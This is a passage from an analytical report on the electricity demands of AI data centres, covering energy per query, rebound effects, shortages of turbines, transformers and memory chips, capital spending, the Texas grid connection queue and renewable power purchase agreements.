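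The evidence on video generation is even weaker. Bahi gives a middle value of 124 Wh for a short clip, based on three estimates from 2025 ranging from 4.3 to 944 Wh. All three are for open-weight models at modest resolutions. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published a measurement for its own video generator.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Source | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Elsworth and colleagues | Measured in service, including site overheads |
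| Chat query, large model | 0.31 | Oviedo and colleagues | Modelled, including site overheads |
| Answer with long reasoning | 3.9 | Oviedo and colleagues | Modelled, including site overheads |
| Answer with reasoning, DeepSeek distilled model | 7.6 | Fortune | Measured one prompt at a time, chips only |
| Agent task with reasoning | 50 | IEA | Calculated for four to six calls, chips only |
| Short video clip | 124 (4.3–944) | Bahi | Middle of three estimates |
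| Coding-agent prompt | 150 (60–290) | Skeptical Science | One user's logs and assumed energy per token |

### What chat cannot explain

The IEA uses the chat figures to ask how much of the industry's electricity they could account for. It takes 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches and four times ChatGPT's reported volume in mid-2025, and allows 1 Wh for each:

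10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days = 3.65 TWh a year.

At an average of 1 Wh per query, AI queries would use less than 1% of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025. The agency calls this average generous, but it is lower than the 1.7 Wh implied by Oviedo and colleagues' scenario in which a tenth of queries need long reasoning. At 1.7 Wh, the total would be 6.2 TWh, or 1.3% of data centre use.

In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie notes that the IEA's 3.65 TWh is only about 2% of the 155 TWh used by AI-focused sites alone, and asks what accounts for the other 98%. An error in the 155 TWh estimate could not plausibly explain so large a gap.

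Training could help explain the 155 TWh, but Ritchie cites a figure of only 0.31 TWh for Grok 4, a large model from xAI. A finished model's figure leaves out developers' experiments and abandoned training runs. The IEA nevertheless says that the balance of AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training models to running them. Video generation could also account for some of the total. To use a tenth of the 155 TWh, users would have to generate about 340 million clips a day at 124 Wh each, or about 10 billion a day at 4.3 Wh each.

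Ritchie thinks the most plausible answer is AI built into other services, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising, translation and office software. People use these constantly without typing a prompt, so they don't appear in chatbot statistics. This explanation fits what is known about how companies use AI, but no public data exists to test it.

The IEA raises the same question about the capacity companies are now building. Kauf writes that investment and projected electricity use imply "surging growth in new modes, like AI agents". Kauf infers this from spending plans, but companies could build capacity for demand that never arrives. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, the tasks would draw an average of 63 GW, about as much as all data centres are expected to draw in 2026. Agents could therefore use the new capacity, but no one outside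 the companies knows how many such tasks people run.

This is why the IEA wants technology companies to disclose more. None of the companies behind the chat figures has said how it expects to divide its future capacity between training, chat, video and agents. According to Bahi, only Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have published figures per query, and Mistral's cover emissions and water rather than energy. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, complains that the major laboratories refuse to quantify their energy use fully. Competitors could use such figures to work out a company's costs, but grid planners would not need them for every product. Yearly electricity use for each broad type of work would help planners a lot.

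### Rebound, or growth at the same time

In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use because they made steam power cheaper. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it exceeds the original saving.

Whether efficiency gains reduce total energy use depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the energy and price of a task both fall by half and people run 50% more tasks, total energy use falls by a quarter. It rises only if they run more than twice as many tasks as before.

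The IEA says that lower costs and more capable tools are encouraging wider use, which it calls the Jevons paradox. Hausfather goes further, arguing that if a 150-fold improvement in chips since 2016 were going to reduce AI's energy use, it would have done so by now. This shows that demand has grown faster than efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth. Over the same period, models became capable of tasks people would pay for, and companies added AI to products that already had billions of users. Demand would have risen for those reasons even at constant prices.

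Research on prices hasn't settled the matter. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) says only that large price cuts alongside rising use are "consistent with" a rebound. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that a 1% fall in price raises use by 1.42%. If that held at all prices, halving both price and energy per task would raise total energy use by about a third. The 1.42% figure comes from a simulated market, so it depends on how the researchers designed the simulation, though the paper presents it as empirical validation.

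The case for a rebound is strongest for agents. Hausfather estimates that the same eight weeks of work would have used 950 kWh on 2020 hardware, more than five times as much. If agents still used that much energy, many people would presumably run fewer of them or none. Measuring the rebound would require data on how customers respond when a provider cuts the price of an unchanged model, and providers hold those data.

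Shortages of computing capacity make the effect harder to see. When customers want more computing than a provider can supply, the provider uses any servers freed by a more efficient model for other work. Electricity use then depends mainly on how many servers the provider can install and power, rather than on the energy used per task. The IEA's High Efficiency Case, one of its alternative projections, assumes the same demand for AI services as the central projection, so it leaves out any increase in use that greater efficiency might cause.

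## Shortages of equipment, chips and capital

A developer can build a data centre in one to two years, but some equipment takes longer to arrive. Spencer and colleagues, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, give average waits of two to three years for transformers and around five years for gas turbines. Grid connections can take five to ten years. Memory chips have been scarce since the second half of 2025, and the largest technology companies plan to spend almost all the cash their businesses generate.

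### Transformers

Utilities need large transformers for their substations, and data centres need smaller ones on site. Manufacturers can't quickly make more of either because skilled workers and grain-oriented steel are in short supply. Transformer cores require this steel, which loses little energy when its magnetic field reverses. Solid-state transformers, a newer design based on power electronics, won't help soon because large ones are not yet on sale and China dominates parts of their supply chain.

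Siemens Energy, a German manufacturer, has raised its transformer capacity by 20% and has €42 billion of orders for grid equipment. At its American competitor GE Vernova, revenue from electrical equipment grew by 25% in a year while the order backlog grew by 30%, so the queue is getting longer. In October 2026 GE Vernova agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage equipment (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). The purchase increases GE Vernova's market share but doesn't in itself increase the world's supply.

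A developer that orders a transformer on the day construction starts may finish the building a year before it can switch on the power. Developers therefore have good reason to order transformers before they have a permit or even a site.

### Gas turbines

Utilities buy gas turbines to supply the grid, and some data centre developers buy them to generate their own electricity. According to the IEA, worldwide orders rose by 70% in 2025 to their highest level in 25 years. Buyers in the United States ordered about 54 GW and buyers elsewhere accounted for nearly 60% of the market, which implies a world total of roughly 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can build 50 to 60 GW a year, so the 2025 orders equalled more than two years of their output.

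The IEA concludes that data centres were not the main cause of the worldwide surge in orders. Spencer and colleagues could link about 10% of the US orders, or 5 GW, directly to data centres. Another 24 GW was for states where data centres' electricity use is high or growing fast, and utilities there may have ordered partly to supply them. Even all 29 GW would be less than a quarter of world orders. Orders outside the United States rose by a third, although data centres add little to electricity demand in most of those countries.

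This conclusion is more secure for total orders than for the increase in 2025. If orders rose by 70% worldwide and by a third outside the United States, US orders nearly tripled, from about 19 GW to 54 GW, and made up almost two-thirds of the worldwide increase. The 29 GW with a direct or possible link to data centres equals more than half of the worldwide increase. But this is an upper limit on the data centres' share, since utilities in those states would have bought some turbines anyway. Orders also rose sharply in states with few data centres, where new factories and electrification are more likely explanations.

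Gas turbine order books have kept growing in 2026. GE Vernova's rose from 83 GW to 100 GW in the first quarter, according to *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows* (Industrial Info Resources, 2026). It reached 116 GW by the end of June, when the company was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). The 116 GW consists of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of slot reservations, which hold a customer's place in the production schedule until it signs a firm order (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). Jaffe (2026) gives totals for the two other large manufacturers.

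| Manufacturer | Order book, mid-2026 (GW) | Output (GW a year) | Expansion plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GE Vernova | 116, including 63 of reservations | 20, targeted for the third quarter of 2026 | 24 GW by 2028, 30 GW by 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 | 22 on average, 2025–2027 | 30 GW between 2028 and 2030 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 35, large turbines only | – | 30% more |

Together the three have orders for about 220 GW, or roughly four years of production at the industry's present capacity. GE Vernova's delivery date of 2031 is consistent with its own plans. If its output rises steadily from a yearly rate of 20 GW in mid-2026 to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, it will ship about 113 GW by the end of 2030, slightly less than it has under contract. The plan leaves little room for delay, and the company shipped only 3 GW between April and June, a yearly rate of 12 GW.

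Manufacturers could shorten the queue by building new factories, but after years of weak orders most prefer to increase output at their existing ones. Siemens Energy is producing more turbines without enlarging its sites, although it could afford to do more. In the financial year that ended in September 2026, its profit margin before special items more than doubled to 12.4%, and its pre-tax free cash flow nearly doubled to €8.8 billion, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). The company announced plans to buy back up to another €9 billion of its own shares.

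Smaller companies have more ambitious plans. Caterpillar, whose turbine production peaked at 1.2 GW in 2022, intends to increase it by 250% by 2030. Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer, aims to build 2 GW of turbines a year by 2028. If both succeed, they will add about 5 GW a year, less than a tenth of what the large manufacturers can already produce.

### Early and duplicate orders

A quoted lead time is how long a customer ordering today would wait if every earlier order went through. Spencer and colleagues describe a "scarcity mentality" among buyers, who rush to order as waits grow, which makes the waits even longer. A buyer can also reserve turbines from two manufacturers for one project, or reserve them for a project that never gets a permit. For example, a manufacturer that builds 20 GW of turbines a year and has 100 GW on order would quote a five-year wait. If customers cancelled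 30 GW of those orders, the wait would fall to three and a half years without any new factory.

Some evidence suggests that the demand is real. GE Vernova's customers turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders between April and June 2026. Siemens Energy's higher margin also suggests that buyers are accepting higher prices, though turbines are only part of the company's business. Buyers would be unlikely to pay more for equipment they didn't expect to use.

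On 28 October GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors that turbine orders and reservations had slowed. The company's July forecast had already suggested a slowdown. GE Vernova (2026) expected at least 125 GW under contract by the end of the year, which required only 9 GW more in six months, after a rise of 33 GW in the previous six. Orders across the whole company still rose by 96% in the third quarter, to $29.3 billion, according to *GE Vernova* (2026), a report on the German site FinanzNachrichten, but that total includes grid equipment, wind turbines and maintenance. These figures don't show why turbine orders slowed. Buyers may have finished booking early, they may see little use in a turbine that arrives in 2031, or they may need fewer new power plants.

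Gas plants can still be built during the five-year wait for turbines, because customers who ordered in 2022 or 2023 are receiving theirs now. The number of new gas plants over the next two years depends mostly on those older orders and on factory output. Today's lead time limits the projects that developers are only now starting.

### Memory chips

Accelerators can work only as fast as their memory supplies them with data, and the parameters they fetch for each token can fill hundreds of gigabytes (GB). Ordinary memory has too few connections to the processor to keep up, so an expensive accelerator would sit idle much of the time. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips beside the processor and connecting them to it with thousands of short links.

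Each new generation of accelerators needs more memory. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 GB in 2023, and Spencer and colleagues expect them to have more than 1,000 GB by 2027.

Manufacturers make all memory chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they cut into chips. The memory maker Micron says that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of conventional memory. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips, and the connections that run through the stack take up space on each chip. A fault in one layer can also ruin the others.

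Switching to high-bandwidth memory therefore reduces the total amount of memory a factory can make. If a manufacturer moves 30% of its wafers from conventional to high-bandwidth memory, it loses 30% of its original output and gains back only 10%, so the total falls by 20%. Phone and computer makers then have less memory to buy, even with every factory running at full capacity.

Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Inventories fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to around three weeks' in late 2025. Buyers who feared a shortage may have amplified both changes by stocking up, but the effects on other industries suggest that the shortage is real. Phone shipments fell by 22% in the third quarter of 2026, the largest drop on record, and IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to memory costs.

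IDC's December 2026 forecast is even gloomier. AI orders and multi-year supply agreements now take up about half of the world's memory capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and by another 12.6% in 2027. It also expects shipments of personal computers to fall to 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005 (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*).

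A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. In April the IEA, relying on IDC's work from 2025, expected the shortage of AI memory to last until at least the end of 2027. In December IDC forecast no relief before the second half of 2028, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). The two dates are not strictly comparable, because the December forecast also covers memory for phones and the flash chips that store files.

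Analysts cited by Spencer and colleagues estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. That limit is high, given that Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 needed about 30 GW, including cooling. It is roughly in line with the annual additions in the IEA's central projection, so the memory shortage makes much faster growth unlikely in the next year or two but does not prevent growth at the projected rate.

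AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory, and manufacturers can then switch more wafers to high-bandwidth memory, which would allow more servers to be equipped. But if chip designers put more memory beside each processor than analysts assumed, the same supply will equip fewer servers.

### Packaging and helium

Packaging, a later step in production, also limited the supply of AI chips in 2025. In this step, a manufacturer encloses the finished silicon in a protective casing that delivers power and carries away heat. For most accelerators, the manufacturer also joins the processor to its stacks of memory at this stage. Production requires processors, memory and packaging capacity together, so a surplus of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

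The 2026 war in the Middle East added a risk to the supply of helium. Chip factories use the gas to cool equipment and prevent contamination, because it conducts heat very well and doesn't react with other chemicals. Spencer and colleagues say that no other gas can replace it in making advanced chips.

Before the war, Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium. Strikes damaged its plants at Ras Laffan, and the partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz restricted shipping. The IEA's report gives two figures for the loss, a cut of around 14% in annual exports and a temporary loss equal to about a third of world production. If the 14% refers to Qatar's own exports, that cut removes only about 5% of world supply, while the temporary loss equals Qatar's entire output for as long as the disruption lasts.

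South Korea and Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from Gulf suppliers. In April their chipmakers were keeping production going with stored helium and contracts with other suppliers. IDC's December forecast attributes the memory shortage to demand from AI data centres, so helium does not appear to have become the main limit.

### Capital spending and debt

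An advanced AI data centre, including its computing equipment, can cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. A 100 MW site can therefore cost $4 billion to $5 billion. Spencer and colleagues estimate that their central projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. Only a fifth of this is for energy equipment such as grid connections, generators and backup power. Developers who have already bought the chips will pay a lot for faster access to power, because the most expensive part of the project sits idle until they get it.

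Five companies do much of the spending. The IEA puts their capital expenditure at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026. The full report gives the 2026 total as $715 billion, which implies about $409 billion in 2025. For comparison, investment in the whole US energy sector was a little under $600 billion in 2024.

The five companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the notes to the report's chart. Some trade coverage lists the colocation company Equinix as one of the five, but it is not in the chart. The IEA's summary calls the five technology companies, while the report's text calls them "hyperscalers and neo-clouds". Neo-clouds are newer companies that rent out AI computing, though the agency counts Oracle, a long-established software company, as one of them.

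The report says that the $715 billion of spending is "largely" on data centres but gives no share. It attributes Amazon's figure to its cloud division, but Amazon doesn't publish a separate cash flow statement for that division, so the figure probably covers the whole company, including its warehouses and delivery vehicles. But the total leaves out much of the cost of buildings that other companies put up and lease to the five.

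Spending is also a poor measure of how much computing capacity the companies are adding. When memory prices rise tenfold, part of a 75% increase in spending goes to higher prices for the same equipment. The 2026 figure was a forecast from early in the year, based on the companies' guidance or, for Microsoft, on the average of analysts' estimates. Full-year results will not be available until early 2027.

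At $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, $715 billion would pay for 14 to 18 GW of AI data centres if the companies spent all of it on them. Building 25 GW a year, the most that the memory supply allows, would cost $1 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The comparison is rough, since costs vary and many other companies and governments also build data centres. But it suggests that money could limit construction at about the same scale as memory, so a larger supply of chips would not automatically lead to many more data centres.

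Until recently, the largest companies paid for their data centres with cash from their businesses. Spencer and colleagues expect capital spending to absorb almost all of that cash in 2026, which pushes the companies towards borrowing. Normally cash-rich AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025.

Investors have become more cautious about the sums involved. Between March and October 2025 the market value of the hyperscalers rose by about $2 trillion, and that of the neo-clouds more than doubled. By February 2026 the neo-clouds had lost almost all of that gain, and the hyperscalers' value had stopped growing. Chip manufacturers' shares kept rising, which the IEA attributes largely to the memory shortage. A company with a falling share price has to issue more shares to raise the same amount, and lenders may charge it more. The hyperscalers can still pay for a great deal from their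 own earnings, so tighter credit would probably slow the neo-clouds first.

A fall in AI shares could also affect the companies that make power equipment. The IEA compared daily share prices before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, allowing for general market movements and changes in US policy. Shares of companies that make large gas turbines and grid equipment now move more closely with AI shares than before. The agency found no statistically significant change for US utilities. The test can't show that AI caused the equipment makers' shares to rise, but it suggests that a fall in AI shares would make new turbine and transformer factories harder to finance, just as their owners began to worry about losing orders.

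## Grid connection queues, clustering and local opposition

A developer with enough money can often outbid others for chips or turbines, but it can rarely shorten the wait for a grid connection. Spencer and colleagues note that in many places this wait can last five to ten years, several times as long as construction.

### From request to connection

A developer first tells the local utility where the site is, how much power it will need and when. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the network and check whether any line or transformer would overload, even with another one out of service, and whether voltages would stay stable. The results show which parts of the grid the utility has to strengthen. The developer then pays or guarantees its share of the cost, and the utility builds the upgrades. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, or ERCOT (2026), which runs most of that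 state's grid, also includes each large site in one of its quarterly stability studies before the site may draw power.

The studies are slow partly because they depend on one another. Suppose a line has 300 MW to spare and three developers each ask for 200 MW. The first project fits, but the second needs a new line, and the cost of the third depends on whether the second goes ahead and pays for that line. If the first developer withdraws, engineers have to redo the other two studies. Texas built its process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects and then had 225 new requests, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026). Proposed power plants add to the work because they need similar studies from the same grid operators.

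Grid construction takes even longer. A new high-voltage line needs a route, permits and transformers, and the utility can't order the work until the studies show what to build. ERCOT expects to finish the transmission plan for its first combined group of projects in autumn 2027. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to Texas legislators by ERCOT's chief executive, says the group study will allocate power to each project year by year from 2028 to 2032. A developer who started building in 2026 could have a finished data centre in 2028 and wait until 2032 for some of its power.

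As with turbines, developers respond by applying early, often before they have found a customer or chosen a site, which lengthens the queue further.

### The Texas queue

Requests to connect large loads in Texas totalled 63 GW in December 2024, 130 GW in April 2025 and over 230 GW in January 2026. ERCOT (2026) counted about 410 GW on 26 March, and ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) puts the total at more than 438 GW by mid-year. By 3 August it was about 474 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* (2026). Data centres' share of the requests rose from about three-quarters to about 90% over the same period. The Texas grid's record peak demand is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023.

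Developers can't build most of this capacity by the dates they have given. Data centres account for about 427 GW of the 474 GW, while the computing equipment in all the world's data centres was rated at 82 GW in 2025. If memory supply limits production of AI servers to at most 25 GW a year, equipping the data centres in the Texas queue alone would take more than a decade of world production.

Some requests are speculative. An applicant may control land and hope to sell it for more once it has a grid connection. Others are duplicates. A company that needs one 500 MW site but applies in four places adds 2 GW to the total. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that much of the queue may fall into these two groups. Nobody has published a count of either, partly because a developer can apply through separate companies and to different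 utilities.

ERCOT's monthly report for April 2026, as Data Center Frontier describes it, shows how early most of the projects were.

| Stage in April 2026 | GW | Share of requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 | 21% |
| Connection requirements met, not yet approved to draw power | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to draw power, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
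| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

About 70% of the requested capacity had joined the queue within the past year, too recently for most projects to be ready, however sound, so the operating share of 1.3% doesn't show how many will succeed. Measuring a success rate would require following the projects that applied in a given year until each had started operating or dropped out, and the rush for AI data centres is too recent for that.

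In April, ERCOT's preliminary forecast put peak demand in 2032 at 368 GW, more than four times the record, with over 250 GW of it from large loads. If utilities build too much, their customers may pay for unused lines, and if they build too little, real projects wait even longer. ERCOT considered scaling down the requests based on the share of earlier projects that had started as planned, but decided to recommend counting the loads that qualify for its new group study instead.

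Connecting even a tenth of the queue, or 47 GW, would strain supply, because Texas added only 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). Proposed power plants in Texas are also waiting to connect, including 225 GW of wind and solar and 57 GW of gas in January 2026, and many of those projects will fail too.

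### Testing which projects are ready

On 18 June 2026 Texas regulators approved Batch Zero, ERCOT's group study for sites of 75 MW or more. It replaces repeated studies of single projects with one study of the whole system, so ERCOT can divide the available capacity among competing sites and plan the grid upgrades for all of them together.

To get in, a developer must already have a suitable study and must supply a technical model of how the site will behave on the grid. Depending on how the project qualifies, the developer may also have to confirm that it controls the land, has a customer, has ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times and has signed a binding contract with a builder.

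Developers on some routes must also post financial security, which Enverus, an energy data company, puts at $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW site. An advanced AI data centre of that size would cost $20 billion to $25 billion, so the security is about 0.1% of the cost. That would deter a landowner without financing, but a large technology company could easily afford it at several sites. Requiring proof of a customer and a building contract should do more to remove duplicate applications, because few companies would sign such contracts for a site they didn't mean to use.

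In the first results, dated 28 July, Vegas reports that about 205 GW was eligible for Batch Zero. A further 274 GW, in 315 projects, had no qualifying study, and 20 GW had a study but no technical model. The total, about 498 GW, is somewhat higher than the 474 GW cited a week later. The first test excluded nearly three-fifths of the queue, but the eligible projects still added up to 2.4 times the state's record demand. ERCOT expected to treat 65 GW of the eligible projects as fixed in the study. Projects totalling another 114 GW would compete for the remaining capacity, and ERCOT had yet to decide on 25 GW.

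ERCOT had also reviewed 290 technical models by August and found only about 18% acceptable at first review. That figure is a poor measure of how serious the developers are, because they had submitted their data in widely differing forms and had 24 days to correct any faults. ERCOT's response to requests for exceptions is better evidence that the test has some force. Of 41 requests, 21 sought to waive the requirement for a qualifying study, and ERCOT doesn't plan to take any of those 21 forward.

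On 3 August the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection, and ERCOT stopped approving the start-up of large ones. ERCOT listed 17 large loads that needed only this approval and could be delayed before the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand over five years is 6.6 GW. The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Most of that capacity must have been further from completion, since ERCOT's list contains every large data centre and cryptocurrency site that was otherwise ready.

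Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* (2026) reports that about 300 projects, nine-tenths of them data centres, have to wait until mid-December. ERCOT's verification report is due on 10 December, and regulators are to discuss it a week later. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that state environmental regulators had resumed their own, separate permit reviews by 18 November. ERCOT has kept its deadline of 9 April 2027 for the study results but says it may need to ask for more time. Texas has shown that readiness tests can reduce the number of projects listed in a queue, but it won't be clear whether they shorten the wait until projects have gone through the new process.

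### Caps and federal orders

The Canadian province of Alberta faced a similar rush after it set out to attract data centres. It received connection requests for 16 GW, more than its peak demand, and its grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW, or 7.5% of the requests. A cap protects the grid immediately, without anyone having to judge which projects are genuine. But the operator still has to divide the 1.2 GW among projects, and a strong project can miss out because a weaker one took some of the capacity.

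Other places are changing the order in which projects connect. Under the usual first come, first served rule, a stalled project keeps its place and holds up those behind it. A "first ready, first connected" rule lets a project with land, permits and money go ahead of it. But developers must then spend more before they know when they will get power, which favours large companies. Some grid operators also give priority to sites away from congested lines, or offer earlier connections to customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is short of capacity. Spencer and colleagues add that some governments now set deadlines for connection studies and penalise grid operators that miss them.

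In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, though not most of Texas's grid. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked it to consider reforming how large loads connect. According to FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026), the commission told PJM in December 2025 to write clear rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant and can limit what they draw from the grid. In January 2026 it also approved a new connection process for large loads at SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States.

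On 18 June 2026, the day Texas approved Batch Zero, FERC issued orders to all six regional grid operators under its authority; FERC (2026) is the order to PJM. Russ Hissom, a utility accountant, writes that they apply to loads of 20 MW and above and make large customers pay more of the cost of grid upgrades. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), by the law firm Willkie, explains that FERC gave guidance but didn't impose a single national tariff. The commission had used a national rule to reform connections for power plants, and lawsuits followed, so separate orders may work faster. But they leave each region with its own rules and queue, so a developer could still apply for the same project in two regions without either operator knowing.

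These reforms can save the time that engineers spend on projects that will never be built, which may be considerable in Texas. However, they do not add power lines, so a project that needs a new line will still have to wait for it.

### Where data centres cluster

The waits also depend on location. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but as much as 20% to 30% of the electricity in the states and metropolitan areas where they are concentrated. Companies cluster data centres in places that offer customers, fibre-optic cables, skilled workers and tax incentives.

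To find out whether this is changing, the IEA mapped existing and planned data centres from commercial project records. It used an algorithm to link sites within 100 km of one another, and counted a group as a cluster if its combined designed capacity was at least 500 MW. More than half of planned capacity is in existing clusters. The share is about 65% for sites under construction and nearly 55% for those only announced. Clusters now hold around 60% of capacity. Including new clusters, that share would pass 65% once the sites under construction open and 70% if developers built everything they have announced.

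Part of this increase probably comes from the size of new sites. The threshold for a cluster is 500 MW, and a single very large data centre can supply most or all of that. The announced projects are the least certain part of the data. The IEA counted only those that had reached a credible stage, but cancelling one gigawatt-scale project could still change the outlook for a region such as the Middle East.

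The pattern varies within the United States, which has about half of the world's capacity. In Virginia and Ohio, nearly all planned capacity would enlarge existing clusters, so the same utilities will face most of the new demand. In Texas, most planned capacity would form new clusters, many of them near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin. Europe's plans are more dispersed than those of the United States or Asia, but clusters would still hold over half of all capacity there.

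### Satellite images of 21 AI sites

The IEA examined 21 sites for very large AI data centres in the United States, with planned capacities from 600 MW to 5 GW, and found 19 of them within 65 km of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people. Such data centres could in principle go to remote places with spare power, since training a model doesn't require users nearby.

That is a loose definition of "near a city". A circle with a radius of 65 km covers about 13,000 square kilometres, and the IEA doesn't say how many randomly chosen sites with a large power line would also qualify. The finding does show that most of these projects are not in remote areas. This matters for local grids because, by the IEA's comparison, the smallest of the 21 would use as much electricity as 600,000 households, while a city of 100,000 people has roughly 40,000.

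The images also show that completed floor space tripled within 18 months. The IEA estimates that installed capacity tripled too, to more than 6 GW across the 21 sites, but it inferred this from the floor space, so the estimate is not independent evidence of growth. The ratio of power to floor space is also changing fast, as a rack of Nvidia's current chips draws about ten times as much power as one from 2020. The 6 GW estimate is therefore better evidence of construction than of electricity use. It is still much more reliable evidence than a connection request, and it equals little more than 1% of the Texas queue.

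### Local opposition

Data centres also need approval from local elected officials, which has become harder to get. Opponents worry about the local environment and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 20 US projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, worth an estimated $98 billion. At the cost per gigawatt of an advanced AI site, that would pay for about 2 to 2.5 GW. The projects' total capacity could be larger if some developers announced only the cost of the buildings.

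The count combines blocked projects with projects delayed by only a few months. It can overstate the effect of local opposition, since some blocked projects may have moved to another county, with no loss of national capacity, and some delayed ones may have been waiting for power anyway. It can also understate the effect, because it omits projects that developers dropped before announcing them because they expected opposition. The count covers a single quarter, so it can't show a trend.

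One decision in a major cluster can matter more than many disputes elsewhere. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data centre applications, according to a headline on the page for DCD's article *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (2026). The county is in the heart of the world's largest data centre cluster, and nearly all the projects planned in Northern Virginia are in or next to that cluster.

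Most state governments, by contrast, have encouraged data centres. At least 37 states offered them tax incentives in late 2025, though Spencer and colleagues think local opposition could threaten this support. For now, a developer turned away by one county can usually find another that wants the tax revenue, but must then file a new connection request and rejoin the queue at the back.

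## Contracts for renewable, nuclear and geothermal power

Many data centre operators buy part of their electricity through power purchase agreements (PPAs), long-term contracts made directly with the owner of a wind farm, solar farm or nuclear plant. A PPA fixes the price of each megawatt-hour, often for ten years or more. The buyer avoids swings in market prices and can count the electricity towards its climate targets. The generator gets a steady income that banks will lend against, so whether a developer builds a new wind farm can depend on having a PPA.

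Many PPAs are purely financial. The generator sells its electricity on its local market, and the two companies settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. If the agreed price is $50 per megawatt-hour, the buyer sends the generator $10 when the market price is $40, and the generator sends the buyer $10 when it is $60. The data centre takes its power from its own grid, which may be in another region and rely on gas or coal. Spencer and colleagues therefore distinguish an operator's "financial" electricity mix from its physical one, and note that the two often differ.

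### Annual and hourly matching

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 MW, or 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. It buys the whole output of a solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours a day and nothing for the other sixteen. Over a year the farm generates exactly as much as the data centre uses, so the operator can claim to run on 100% solar power. Counted hour by hour, the result is very different:

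matched share = (100 MW × 8 hours) ÷ 2,400 MWh = 33%.

During the day, other customers use the farm's spare 200 MW. At night the data centre takes 1,600 MWh from whatever other plants are running. Buying a second, identical solar farm would raise the annual figure to 200% but leave the hourly figure at 33%.

To reach 80%, the operator would need batteries that store 1,120 MWh each day for use at night, ignoring losses. Matching every hour would take 1,600 MWh of storage in this simple example and much more in practice, because solar farms produce less in winter and under cloud. Wind farms often produce at night, so adding them reduces the need for batteries.

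The IEA found in its 2025 analysis that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can match up to about 80% of demand hour by hour at roughly the same cost as annual matching. The finding does not apply to a site that buys only solar power. Getting close to 100% costs more, mainly because of the extra storage, but it also protects the buyer from high market prices. Google and Microsoft aim to match their use hourly by 2030. Google has also worked with the American utilities NV Energy and Xcel Energy on special tariffs that bring new low-emissions power onto their grids.

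Annual matching can still cut emissions. If the solar farm's daytime surplus replaces gas power, it can offset the emissions from the gas power that the data centre uses at night. But in a region with plenty of solar power at midday, the surplus may only displace power from other solar farms, while the data centre still uses gas power at night.

### What the renewable contracts cover

Data centre companies signed renewable PPAs for more than 40 TWh in 2025, about 40% of the corporate total worldwide. Buyers in the United States accounted for around 16 TWh of this. European contracts covered nearly 15 TWh, ten times as much as in 2021.

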